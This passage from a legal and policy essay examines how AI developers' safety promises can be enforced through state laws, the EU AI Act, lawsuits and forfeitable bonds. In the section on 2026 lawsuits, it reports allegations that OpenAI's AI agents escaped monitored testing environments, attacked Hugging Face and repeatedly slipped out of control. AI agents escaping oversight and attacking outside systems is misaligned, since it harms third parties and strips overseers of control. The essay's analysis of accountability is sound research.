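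The two documents also make it unclear which promises SB 53 covers. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is the foundation of its approach and the newer document explains how its practices meet specific regulations. A developer could put its ambitious promises in one document and the legal minimum in another, then argue that the state can enforce only the second. The ban on misleading statements would still apply to both.

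### New York, Illinois and Europe

New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models. New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law but requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticised all three states' laws for not requiring developers' safety practices to be good enough.

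The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", whatever they have promised. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

| | California | New York | European Union |
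|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
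| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

Under the safety chapter of the European code, a signatory must write a framework and go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model and disagree with that judgment. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. Few claimants in a contract case could persuade a judge to order either.

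Meta refused to sign the code, but it is still bound by the AI Act and has to show in some other way that it has met the same duties. Signing doesn't create a contract between the developer and members of the public, and the Commission, like California's Attorney General, may decide not to act.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

California's Attorney General also has an agreement with OpenAI that covers safety. OpenAI began as a charity, and state attorneys general supervise charities' assets, so to reorganise its business as a for-profit company it had to satisfy the attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated. In September 2025 the two attorneys general told OpenAI's board that its charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that this "will be required and enforced by our respective offices" (MLex, 2025).

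The next month, OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta. The nonprofit kept control of a safety and security committee that can require safeguards, including stopping the release of a model. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Bonta, in turn, did not oppose the reorganisation.

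This memorandum avoids most of the problems with acceptance. OpenAI made its promises to a particular official, Bonta, who had asked for them and gave up something valuable in return. OpenAI couldn't cancel them by publishing a new version on its website. Even if a court decided the memorandum wasn't a contract, Bonta would still have his powers over charities.

But the memorandum mostly governs who decides and what they may consider. The committee can stop a dangerous release, but it has no duty to do so at a specified threshold. If it approved a model after a careless review, Bonta would have to argue about the quality of its judgment, which would be far harder than showing that OpenAI had abolished the committee.

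The public can't easily make Bonta enforce the memorandum either. After evidence emerged in Musk's trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups, wanted him to revisit the memorandum, arguing that it protected neither the nonprofit's mission nor its billions of dollars in charitable assets. The coalition could write to Bonta, but it wasn't a party to the memorandum.

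### The 2026 lawsuits

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. He had opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. Public nuisance law covers serious interference with the public's safety or rights.

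Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments under constant oversight, and that these assurances were misleading. He says OpenAI removed safeguards for its experiments, missed or ignored signs over several weeks that its AI agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and later admitted that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

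These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray it. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*) that every major laboratory had identified the same challenge and that the suit seemed to single OpenAI out. He said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

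On the deception claim, Bonta has an advantage over someone suing for a broken promise. A statement such as "We monitor our tests" describes what a company is doing now, so he needn't prove that the company intended to break its word. OpenAI could still call phrases such as "appropriate safeguards" puffery, or argue that one escape doesn't show that its earlier statements were false. The alleged warning signs matter because they might show that OpenAI had reason to know that its tests weren't under control.

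The Unfair Competition Law may also cost a company more than SB 53. It caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In *People v Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per communication. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky and to change how it operates.

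Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) presents OpenAI's published statements about safety as part of a misleading marketing campaign. A judge could easily dismiss one of them, that safety is "core to our mission", as puffery under the reasoning in *Singh v Cigna*. Florida seems to have a better argument about OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, because parents plausibly relied on them when deciding whether to let their children use it.

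Eight more states, including Iowa and Arizona, filed separate suits on 14 October under their consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reported that they accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to harm themselves or others. Iowa's attorney general said that OpenAI was "lying to Iowans". OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The main allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, so the states could win without any court considering OpenAI's promises about catastrophic risk.

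The four nonprofits that quoted Anthropic's registration statement rely on almost the opposite kind of evidence. On 12 November they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block the development of more advanced models, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026). In their complaint they mostly accept what the companies have said about the dangers, quoting Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly" and Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon". They allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent the harm.

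If that argument succeeded, a developer could lose partly because it had been honest about the risks. This might discourage others from publishing similar warnings, although SB 53 and securities law limit how far a large developer can play down a danger it knows about. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the day after the filing, when no court had ruled on the claims.

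The nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property, which Kasky didn't have to do. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v Aetna* (2023) that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time and other resources to respond to an unlawful practice. If the nonprofits show this and prove that the companies acted unlawfully, they will still face the problem from the supermarket case, because a judge would have to define which models the companies may not develop and then supervise some of the largest research programmes in the world.

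## How large a bond must be to change the developer's choice

If a developer expects to earn $1 billion by releasing a model early, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is only 0.1% of that. By posting a bond, the developer can put much more money at stake without waiting for legislators to raise the maximum.

A bond can show that a developer is sincere when it makes a promise, and it can make breaking the promise unprofitable later. A fairly small bond may be enough to show sincerity. Suppose that posting a $400 million bond for a year would earn a developer an extra $50 million from cautious customers, and that holding the money costs $4 million. A developer that means to keep its promise comes out ahead. One that already plans to break the promise and has a 25% chance of being caught would forfeit $100 million on average, which is more than it would earn. It wouldn't post the bond, so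 customers could reasonably treat the bond as a sign of sincerity.

But six months later, the sincere developer might discover that skipping a promised test would earn it $1 billion and still cost it only $100 million on average. The bond would then be far too small to deter it, even though the developer intended to keep its promise when it posted the bond.

### What kind of signal a bond sends

Economists and political scientists call an action a costly signal if it is expensive enough to make people believe the person taking it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). It used four kinds of signal that Quek (2020) had set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*:

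- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that will be costly to break, such as a promise to test a model.
- **Sunk costs** are built in from the start, such as the price of a large testing facility.
- **Instalment costs** fall due later, such as the cost of continuing inspections.
- **Reducible costs** come up front, but the sender can earn them back through what it does afterwards. CSET's examples include investing in models whose workings are easier to understand.

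The smoke ball company's deposit was a weak signal that it would pay its customers, because it could take the money back whether or not it paid them. Announcing the deposit gave the company a little more reason to pay, because customers might think worse of a company that advertised its sincerity and then refused.

A cash bond that the developer gets back only if it keeps its promise is much closer to a reducible cost. If a bank or insurer guarantees the payment instead, the developer pays a regular fee, which is an instalment cost. It also ties its hands by agreeing to lose a large sum if it breaks the promise.

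In Quek's experiments, all four kinds of signal could make the sender more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. This is mildly encouraging for small cash bonds, though Quek was studying signals in international relations. Credibility also depends on what the audience believes the sender will do, and the sender may not do it, as in *Carlill*.

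### The deterrence condition

To work out how large a bond must be to deter a breach, let G be the developer's gain from breaking its promise, B the bond, and q the chance that somebody detects the breach and proves it. A developer that breaks its promise gains G and loses qB on average. Breaking the promise pays if G is greater than qB, so to deter the developer the bond must satisfy:

B ≥ G/q

If the two sides are equal, the developer neither gains nor loses on average, so the bond should be slightly larger.

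| Gain from breaking the promise | Chance of detection and proof | Smallest bond that deters |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100% | $1 million |
| $1 billion | 100% | $1 billion |
| $1 billion | 50% | $2 billion |
| $1 billion | 25% | $4 billion |
| $1 billion | 5% | $20 billion |

A fine works the same way. If a developer is certain to pay a $1 million fine for breaking a rule, the fine deters it only if it would gain less than $1 million from the violation. If the chance of paying is 25%, the gain must be below $250,000.

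A 25% chance of collecting the bond isn't especially pessimistic for a promise about what happens inside a laboratory. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance of noticing a breach, a 70% chance of proving it if they notice, and a 70% chance of collecting the bond if they prove it. Their overall chance of collecting is then about 25%.

The formula assumes the developer cares only about its average profit. But it might also lose customers, staff or political support by breaking its commitment. If these losses would cost it $400 million on average, the bond needs to outweigh only the remaining $600 million of gain, and $2.4 billion is enough. A developer unusually willing to gamble would need a larger bond.

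The smoke ball company stood to save £100 by refusing to pay Mrs Carlill. If it had risked forfeiting the whole £1000 by refusing, then by the formula a 10% chance of her proving her claim would have been enough to make refusal unprofitable. But nobody could take the £1000, so the bond in the formula was zero.

Even if the £1000 had been forfeitable, it was only enough for ten rewards, so it would have worked only while there were few claims. With twenty valid claims, the company could have saved £2000 by refusing them all, and even the certain loss of a £1000 bond couldn't have deterred it. A developer's bond has the same weakness if it covers several promises, or one promise that the developer can keep breaking, because the developer has nothing more to lose from the bond once it has forfeited the money.

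### The price of a three-month delay

Suppose a developer has promised to delay a model for three months if an outside institute finds it dangerous. If the developer would lose all its revenue during the delay, it would gain a quarter of a year's revenue by breaking the promise. With a 25% chance that the breach is detected and proved, its expected loss is a quarter of the bond, so the bond must equal a full year's revenue to offset the gain.

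SB 53's strictest rules can apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a developer at that threshold, three months' revenue is $125 million and the bond is $500 million. For one with $40 billion in annual revenue, three months' revenue is $10 billion and the bond is $40 billion, about half of the $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share offering.

These figures are probably too high, because a developer can keep selling its existing models during a delay. It may also save some computing costs, and some customers will buy the new model later. If the delay costs the $40 billion developer only a fifth of its revenue for those three months, it would gain $2 billion by breaking the promise, and the required bond falls to $8 billion.

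On the other hand, a developer may care more about losing its lead than about losing a few months' sales. The LessWrong post imagined Anthropic losing $2 billion of its valuation a day, which would imply a loss of $180 billion over 90 days and a bond of $720 billion. No developer could plausibly post a bond that large. However, Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay, which is a reason to doubt that the loss would be so large.

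The size of the bond should depend on how much the developer itself expects to gain from breaking its commitment, which outsiders can only estimate. They have to do so before anyone knows how good the model will be or how close competitors are. Sizing the bond for the strongest temptation the developer is reasonably likely to face would be safer, but it makes the bond more expensive for a developer that never faces such a temptation.

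### What a bond costs an honest developer

A developer that keeps its promise should get its $4 billion back, but until then it has to do without the money or pay somebody to guarantee it. If this costs 1% a year, the bond costs $40 million a year.

The developer could also lose the bond by mistake if an arbitrator misread an ambiguous test result or decided that a sensible change to a safeguard broke the promise. A 1% chance each year of wrongly losing $4 billion costs another $40 million a year on average.

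Mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because a developer that may lose its bond anyway has less reason to keep its promise. If w is the chance that an honest developer wrongly forfeits the bond, breaking the promise increases the chance of forfeiture only by q minus w. The condition becomes:

B ≥ G/(q − w)

If a developer would gain $1 billion by breaking its commitment, and a real breach has a 25% chance of being caught, the bond must be $4 billion. If an honest developer also has a 5% chance of being penalized by mistake, the bond must be $5 billion. The honest developer would then lose $250 million on average through mistakes, and holding the money for a year would cost $50 million more. If mistakes were as likely as catching a real breach, no bond would be large enough.

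Better evidence makes the bond cheaper. If inspectors could raise the chance of catching and proving a breach to 80%, with hardly any mistakes, a $1.25 billion bond would deter a breach worth the same $1 billion to the developer, and the cost of holding the bond would fall to $12.5 million a year.

Even a cheap deposit may attract few takers. Halpern, French and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, studied 2,538 smokers who worked for the pharmacy company CVS Caremark or were relatives or friends of its employees. They randomly assigned each to usual help with quitting or to one of four incentive programmes. Two programmes offered rewards worth about $800 for quitting. The other two required smokers to deposit $150 of their own money, which they could get back with about $650 more if they quit but would lose if they kept smoking.

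Of the smokers offered a reward programme, 90% accepted, compared with 13.7% of those offered a deposit programme. After six months, 15.7% of everyone offered a reward had stopped smoking, compared with 10.2% of everyone offered a deposit and 6% of those who got the usual help. But among people who would have accepted either programme, Halpern and colleagues estimated that the success rate was 13 percentage points higher with deposits than with rewards, with a plausible range of 3 to 23.

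Companies are not much like individual smokers, so the 13.7% acceptance rate is not a forecast for AI developers. The trial does suggest that a voluntary bond could work well for those who post it but have little effect on the industry if few developers do. It also suggests caution about treating a refusal as proof of insincerity, because all the smokers had said they were interested in ways to quit, yet most of those offered a deposit programme turned it down.

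A government or large customer could encourage developers to post a bond by rewarding those that do. For example, a hospital group might buy only from bonded developers. The reward would have to cover the cost of holding the money and the risk of losing it by mistake.

The smokers also had to prove they had quit by sending in saliva samples, or urine samples if they used nicotine replacements. The researchers counted anyone who didn't send a sample as still smoking. A bond could similarly require the developer to produce an outside certificate of compliance or lose the money. This would be much more likely to catch a breach than waiting for an outsider to discover one.

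### Pledges with nothing at stake

The White House pledge of 2023 set no penalty, so companies' record under it gives some idea of what they do without a bond. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the original fifteen companies and Apple, which joined in 2024. It divided the pledge's eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

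Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The companies averaged only 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this commitment.

These scores measure what the companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about publishing information, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some high scores are also misleading. The average for watermarking was 92%, partly because companies without audio or visual models passed automatically.

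Every company published something about its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had shared non-public information with the government. This fits the idea that companies mainly keep promises when doing so is cheap or profitable, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure what each promise cost. They also had no bonded companies for comparison, so they couldn't test whether a bond would have raised the scores.

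Their scoring shows how hard it would be to decide whether a developer had broken such vague promises and should lose its bond. Two researchers scored every company separately, using the same public evidence, and disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter. A developer and its opponents would probably disagree more often, with billions of dollars at stake.

### When a fine becomes a price

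A small bond could even encourage a developer to break its promise. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were at least ten minutes late. The fine was less than $3 at the time, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

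Over the next few weeks, the number of late parents at those six centres almost doubled, while it hardly changed at the other four. When the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept arriving late.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting and now felt they were paying for the service. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents inferred from the 10-shekel fine that nothing worse would happen if they were late. Before the fine, they might have worried that a centre would expel their child if they were late too often.

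An AI developer might react the same way if its contract made the bond the only penalty for a breach. Suppose the developer expects a breach to cost it $500 million in lost trust. It then posts a $1 billion bond, which it would have a 25% chance of forfeiting after a breach. This adds $250 million to the average cost of a breach. But if customers come to see the bond as the agreed price of an early release, the loss of trust might fall to $100 million. The total deterrent would then be $350 million, less than the $500 million before the bond.

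Other research gives reasons to doubt that this happens often. For *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described a similar day-care centre to people in an online survey, who expected to be late less often if they had to pay a fine. The researchers acknowledged that people may not do what they say in a survey. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001) studied real drivers in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection in a Series of Experiments*, and found that they ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught increased, as the formula would predict.

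Gneezy and Rustichini found it easy to imagine that no parent would be late if the fine were very large, and they didn't claim that fines always backfire. Companies already compare costs and profits when they make decisions, so a bond may change their attitude less than the fine changed the parents'. The main danger is a bond large enough to look like full payment for a breach but too small to make the breach unprofitable.

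### What bonds did to oil drillers

The best evidence that bonds can change companies' behaviour comes from Texas. An oil company is supposed to plug a well it has finished using, but a company that goes bankrupt can leave the job to the state. A company has less reason to avoid damage it will never be able to pay for, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

A 2001 Texas law required all oil and gas operators to post bonds, starting when each company renewed its annual licence from March 2002. According to Counsel Stack's *Texas Statutes*, a company with up to ten wells must post $25,000, one with 11 to 99 must post $50,000, and one with 100 or more must post $250,000.

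*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) compares the companies' records before and after the change, and its online appendix gives the industry-wide results. Departing companies left 65% fewer unplugged wells per lease they had operated. Violations of water protection rules fell by 25% per lease. Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69% per active drilling rig, or by 51% when Boomhower used neighbouring Louisiana to allow for changes that affected both states.

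The bonds worked partly by driving companies out of business. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of companies left the industry, up from about 17% the year before. About 7% of the largest fifth left each year. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explained that insurers based their prices on a driller's finances and safety record. Many small companies cut production, and those with the worst environmental records left the industry.

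A fifth of Texas operators had revenue below about $27,000 a year, so even the smallest bond was roughly a year's revenue for them. The largest company had revenue of more than $2 billion, and a $250,000 bond could hardly have influenced its decisions. But the large companies already had better records, so the bond had less to improve.

Frontier developers, like the largest drillers, can pay an ordinary fine or clean up an ordinary accident. But even the richest developer couldn't pay for the damage from a pandemic, so for a catastrophe it has the same judgment-proof problem as the smallest driller. The Texas evidence is therefore encouraging for bonds in general, but it doesn't show that a modest bond would change a developer's behaviour.

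An insurer that guaranteed a developer's bond might also check the developer's safety, as the insurers did with drillers, but it would have much less experience to work from than they did. Still, a $4 billion bond is easier to insure than the catastrophe Anthropic warned investors about, because the insurer can't lose more than $4 billion, however much harm the model does.

### Whether the money will be there

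A bond deters a developer only if the developer expects to lose the money. American coal companies must restore the land after mining and provide a financial guarantee in case they don't. States can let a financially strong company give a self-bond, which is its own promise to pay.

Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, put their self-bonds at about $2 billion. Insurance Journal's *U.S. to Hear Concerns Over Coal Mines’ Self-Bonding* (2016), which used the companies' securities filings, gave $3.6 billion for Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources.

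In 2015, Wyoming found that one company no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond. The company went bankrupt before doing so. Wyoming could have made it stop mining, but decided the company was more likely to restore the land if it kept earning money. The state therefore let it continue without a valid bond, in return for a priority claim to $61 million if the company went into liquidation. The company replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order.

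By October 2017 the three bankrupt companies had replaced their self-bonds or were expected to, so taxpayers may not have had to pay. But Wyoming had no reliable guarantee when it was most likely to need one. GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

The outcome was worse for some coal companies that self-insured against claims from miners with black lung disease. Three of them went bankrupt between 2014 and 2016, and GAO reported that they left a public fund responsible for an estimated $865 million in benefits. They had put up $27.4 million in collateral, about 3% of that amount.

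A developer's promise to pay $4 billion from its own funds would be a self-bond. A company as rich as Anthropic looks much safer today than a struggling coal company. But a serious safety failure could lead to lawsuits, lost customers and a falling share price, all just as the bond became payable. A government that relied on the developer's models might also be reluctant to collect, as Wyoming was. A third party should hold or guarantee the money, though this isn't completely safe either. GAO found that Alabama had collected only $127,000 of $760,000 in bonds from an insolvent guarantor.

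A company may also try to move its risky business to another company that the bond doesn't cover. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* describes research into whether rich oil companies avoid the costs of plugging old wells by selling them to poorly funded companies that may go bankrupt. A developer could similarly train a model in a subsidiary that hasn't posted a bond.

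### Why the bond can be much smaller than the harm

The previous estimates of a bond's size don't depend on how much harm a breach could do, because the bond only has to outweigh what the developer would gain. A $4 billion bond could prevent a breach that would cause a pandemic, even if the pandemic's harm came to $100 trillion, or 25,000 times the bond. Similarly, a driver who runs a red light might kill somebody but saves only a minute or two, so a fine of a few hundred dollars can be enough to make the driver stop.

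This works only if the developer loses the bond for breaking its promise, whether or not anyone gets hurt. If the developer instead lost the bond only after a pandemic, and breaking the promise had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing one, the bond would have to be at least $10 trillion to deter a $1 billion gain.

A bond that is large enough to deter may be much too small to compensate victims. Texas's bonds improved oil and gas companies' behaviour but raised far too little to clean up after those that failed. For a company with 100 wells, the state's $250,000 bond comes to $2,500 a well, while NBER puts the typical cost of plugging one at $20,000 to $180,000. After a wave of bankruptcies, campaigners told the Texas Observer that taxpayers would have to pay for plugging abandoned wells.

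The size of the bond could still reasonably be based on the harm, because outsiders may be able to estimate the harm better than the developer's gain. If a breach would cause $10 billion in harm on average, as in the pandemic example, and had a 25% chance of being detected and proved, a $40 billion bond would make the breach unprofitable unless the developer gained more than $10 billion. But holding that bond would cost an honest developer $400 million a year, ten times as much as a $4 billion bond.

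Sometimes a developer could gain so much by breaking its commitment that no bond it could post would deter it. If a developer believed that reaching a far more capable model three months before its competitors was worth $1 trillion, the bond would have to be $4 trillion. No company could post that much, so someone would need the power to stop the developer directly, such as a regulator that can block a release or a judge who can grant an injunction in time.

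## How to draft a bond for a safety commitment

By early December 2026, no frontier developer had publicly posted a bond that it would lose for breaking a safety commitment. Much of the drafting is familiar because builders, miners and oil drillers have long posted bonds. A safety bond is harder in one respect, because often nobody can show a loss when a developer breaks its commitment. The drafter has to make the money payable anyway, in a form that a court will enforce.

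### Who holds the money

The payee is most likely to need the money when the developer is in trouble, so the drafter should start with what would happen in a bankruptcy.

| Who holds or guarantees the money | If the developer goes bankrupt | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The payee normally has to share what is left with other creditors | This is a self-bond, like the coal companies' |
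| An escrow agent, who follows both sides' instructions | The money is usually safe if the developer has only a right to get it back by complying | Much depends on the wording |
| A trustee | The money belongs to the trust, not to the developer | It ties up the whole sum |
| A surety, usually an insurer | The surety pays from its own funds | It can usually raise the developer's defences, and may itself fail |
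| A bank that has issued a letter of credit | The bank pays when it receives the right document | It may have to pay on an unjustified demand |

Money held for a stated purpose can be kept from a bankrupt company's creditors even if there is little paperwork. In *Barclays Bank v Quistclose* (1970), a lender gave a struggling company about £210,000 to pay a dividend. The company put the money in a separate account at Barclays, told the bank what it was for, and collapsed before paying the dividend. Barclays wanted to use the money to reduce the company's overdraft, but the House of Lords held that it had to go back to the lender. A developer's bond should be documented more fully, naming the trustee, the account and everyone who might receive the money.

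The developer should hand over the money while its finances are healthy, because a bankruptcy court can often recover what a failing company gave away shortly before it collapsed. The bond should never become payable just because the developer is insolvent, since English and American courts often refuse to enforce such clauses.

A letter of credit avoids tying up cash, and the developer would find it hard to block payment. In *Edward Owen v Barclays* (1978), an English company agreed to supply greenhouses to Libyan customers. The customers didn't set up the payment arrangements they had promised, but still demanded money under the company's performance guarantee. The Court of Appeal held that the bank had to pay because the bank had no clear evidence of fraud. A developer should therefore insist that the bank pay only on a certificate from a neutral evaluator, not on the payee's word.

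The bond's guarantor must also be independent of the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, warns that the largest AI companies would insure themselves through "pure captives", insurers they own, if the law let them.

### What makes the money payable

The easiest trigger to enforce is one that anyone can verify from public dates, such as failing to publish a report by 30 June or releasing a model before an outside review has appeared. A trustee can check either in an afternoon. If the bond were payable when the developer released "an unacceptably dangerous model", the two sides could argue for years about what the model could do and how much danger was acceptable.

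*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies agree to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. It recommends making it easy to tell whether a company has met its obligations, and having companies owe small sums before large ones, partly to show that they mean to be bound and partly to test the arrangement. A safety bond could similarly include a modest charge for each day a report is late, so that the trustee and the evaluator would deal with a small claim before a large one.

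A late report matters much less than a dangerous release. A drafter can tie the bond more closely to dangerous releases by having an evaluator judge the risk beforehand. For example, the developer could lose $1 billion if it releases a model before a named evaluator has certified that its safeguards meet a published standard. Because the evaluator makes the difficult judgment, the trustee only has to check for the certificate.

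The evaluator could then block a release by doing nothing, so the bond might let the developer go ahead if it gets no answer within 60 days. The 60 days should start only when the evaluator confirms that it has what it needs, because otherwise the developer would have a reason to hold back important documents until day 59. An arbitrator should be able to settle any dispute over whether the evaluator has what it needs.

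### Who decides, and what they can see

A court can compel witnesses and gives its reasons in public, but it is slow, and few judges know much about AI. An arbitrator can be a specialist, and well over 100 countries will enforce the award, but the hearing is usually private. The quickest method is expert determination, in which the parties agree in advance to accept an expert's answer to a particular question. It works well for a question like "Did the report cover this model?" but less well for a dispute about whether somebody lied.

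*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of how English courts would treat that promise, recommended having a panel of experts calculate damages, because judges might dismiss claims about very advanced AI as "remote speculation" until such AI existed. But it also predicted that a developer would push for sceptics on the panel. A developer negotiating a safety bond would have the same incentive to favour evaluators who think dangerous capabilities are a long way off. The parties could agree on several evaluators before signing and let an arbitration institution pick one when a dispute arises.

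Anthropic has written sensible independence rules for the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, the individual reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the organisation shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income. Reviewers must protect confidential information but may otherwise publish their criticisms. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, which would be a poor arrangement if they were deciding whether it lost a $1 billion bond.

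The evaluator needs enough access to check whether the bond's trigger has occurred. Anyone can check online whether a report has appeared, but checking whether a developer has paused training would require records of its computing use, and probably interviews with its staff. The bond should treat a refusal to provide these as a breach, because otherwise a developer with something to hide would do better by refusing.

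### Who gets the money

A payee who stands to receive $1 billion will look hard for a breach, which is useful if breaches are easy to hide. American law relies on the same motive when it gives whistleblowers 15% to 30% of what the government recovers from companies that defraud it. But if the trigger is vague, the payee also has a reason to invent a breach. In *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (1993), Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy raised a similar worry about regulators that could keep a polluter's bond. The payee can still have this incentive, provided someone else decides whether a breach occurred.

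A payee may also be too friendly to the developer, as Wyoming was to its coal company. For example, a charity that depends on the developer's donations might not want to claim the bond. The trustee should therefore pay as soon as the evaluator certifies a breach, even if the payee hasn't asked for the money.

A rival developer would be very good at detecting a breach, but a bond between competitors would raise antitrust problems. A charity that funds independent tests of AI models seems a better beneficiary. It knows what to look for, and if the developer forfeits the bond by withholding safety information, the charity can use the money to uncover some of that information.

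### How long the terms stay fixed

The developer should attach the exact text of the commitment to the bond, and keep only the right to make it stricter.

A fixed period of one to three years seems reasonable for the bond. A developer is unlikely to accept a ten-year term when nobody knows what AI will look like in three years. But the trustee should keep the money for some months after the period ends, because outsiders may not discover a breach straight away. Ninety days is plenty of time to notice a missed report, but even two years might be too short to discover a secret training run.

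### Legal forms that work without a bargain

Several legal forms can bind a developer even though the public gives it nothing in return.

A deed needs no consideration. An English company can make one by stating clearly in the document that it is a deed and having two authorised people sign it, or one director in front of a witness. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a companion post by the same law student, suggests using a deed for a Windfall Clause that is purely a gift. English judges won't order someone to perform a promise that is purely a gift, but this hardly matters for a bond, because the payee can still sue for the money.

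A trust needs no payment in return either, once the developer has transferred the money to the trustee. English law generally requires a trust to have identifiable beneficiaries or a charitable purpose, so a trust "to make AI go well" might fail. But the developer could validly require the trustee to pay the money to a named charity if no report appears by 30 June, and to return it to the developer if one does.

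The developer could also make an ordinary contract with the charity. *England & Wales & Windfalls* suggests that a small payment from the charity, or help with the developer's other donations, would be enough consideration, and advises using a deed as well in case something goes wrong. It also advises against letting the charity advertise the developer's participation. If several developers signed and publicly urged others to do so, a British regulator might see this as coordination between competitors, which it can punish with a fine of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

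American courts are unusually willing to enforce promises to charities. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, a longer report on the same proposal, argued that a company's promise to donate would bind it even if the charity gave nothing in return. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a court can enforce a pledge to a charity without proof that anyone relied on it. California and New York still require someone to have acted on the pledge, but O'Keefe and colleagues thought setting up an organisation to receive the money would be enough.

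Pennsylvania has the simplest solution. Under a 1927 statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Pennsylvania Statutes Title 33 P.S. Frauds, Statute of § 6* (2025), a signed written promise doesn't fail for lack of consideration if it states "that the signer intends to be legally bound". Raymond Wirth used such words when he pledged $150,000 to Drexel University in Philadelphia, shortly before he died in 2000. In *Matter of Wirth*, New York's highest court applied the statute and held the pledge valid.

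Nobody in that case disputed that Pennsylvania law applied. A Californian developer would need some real connection with the state, such as a charity based there, or a court might refuse to apply its law. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in *Socko v Mid-Atlantic Systems* (2015) that an employer couldn't use the statute to impose a non-compete agreement on an existing employee in return for nothing. The statute also only makes up for missing consideration, so it wouldn't make a bond enforceable if a court considered it a penalty.

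### Why a court might call the bond a penalty

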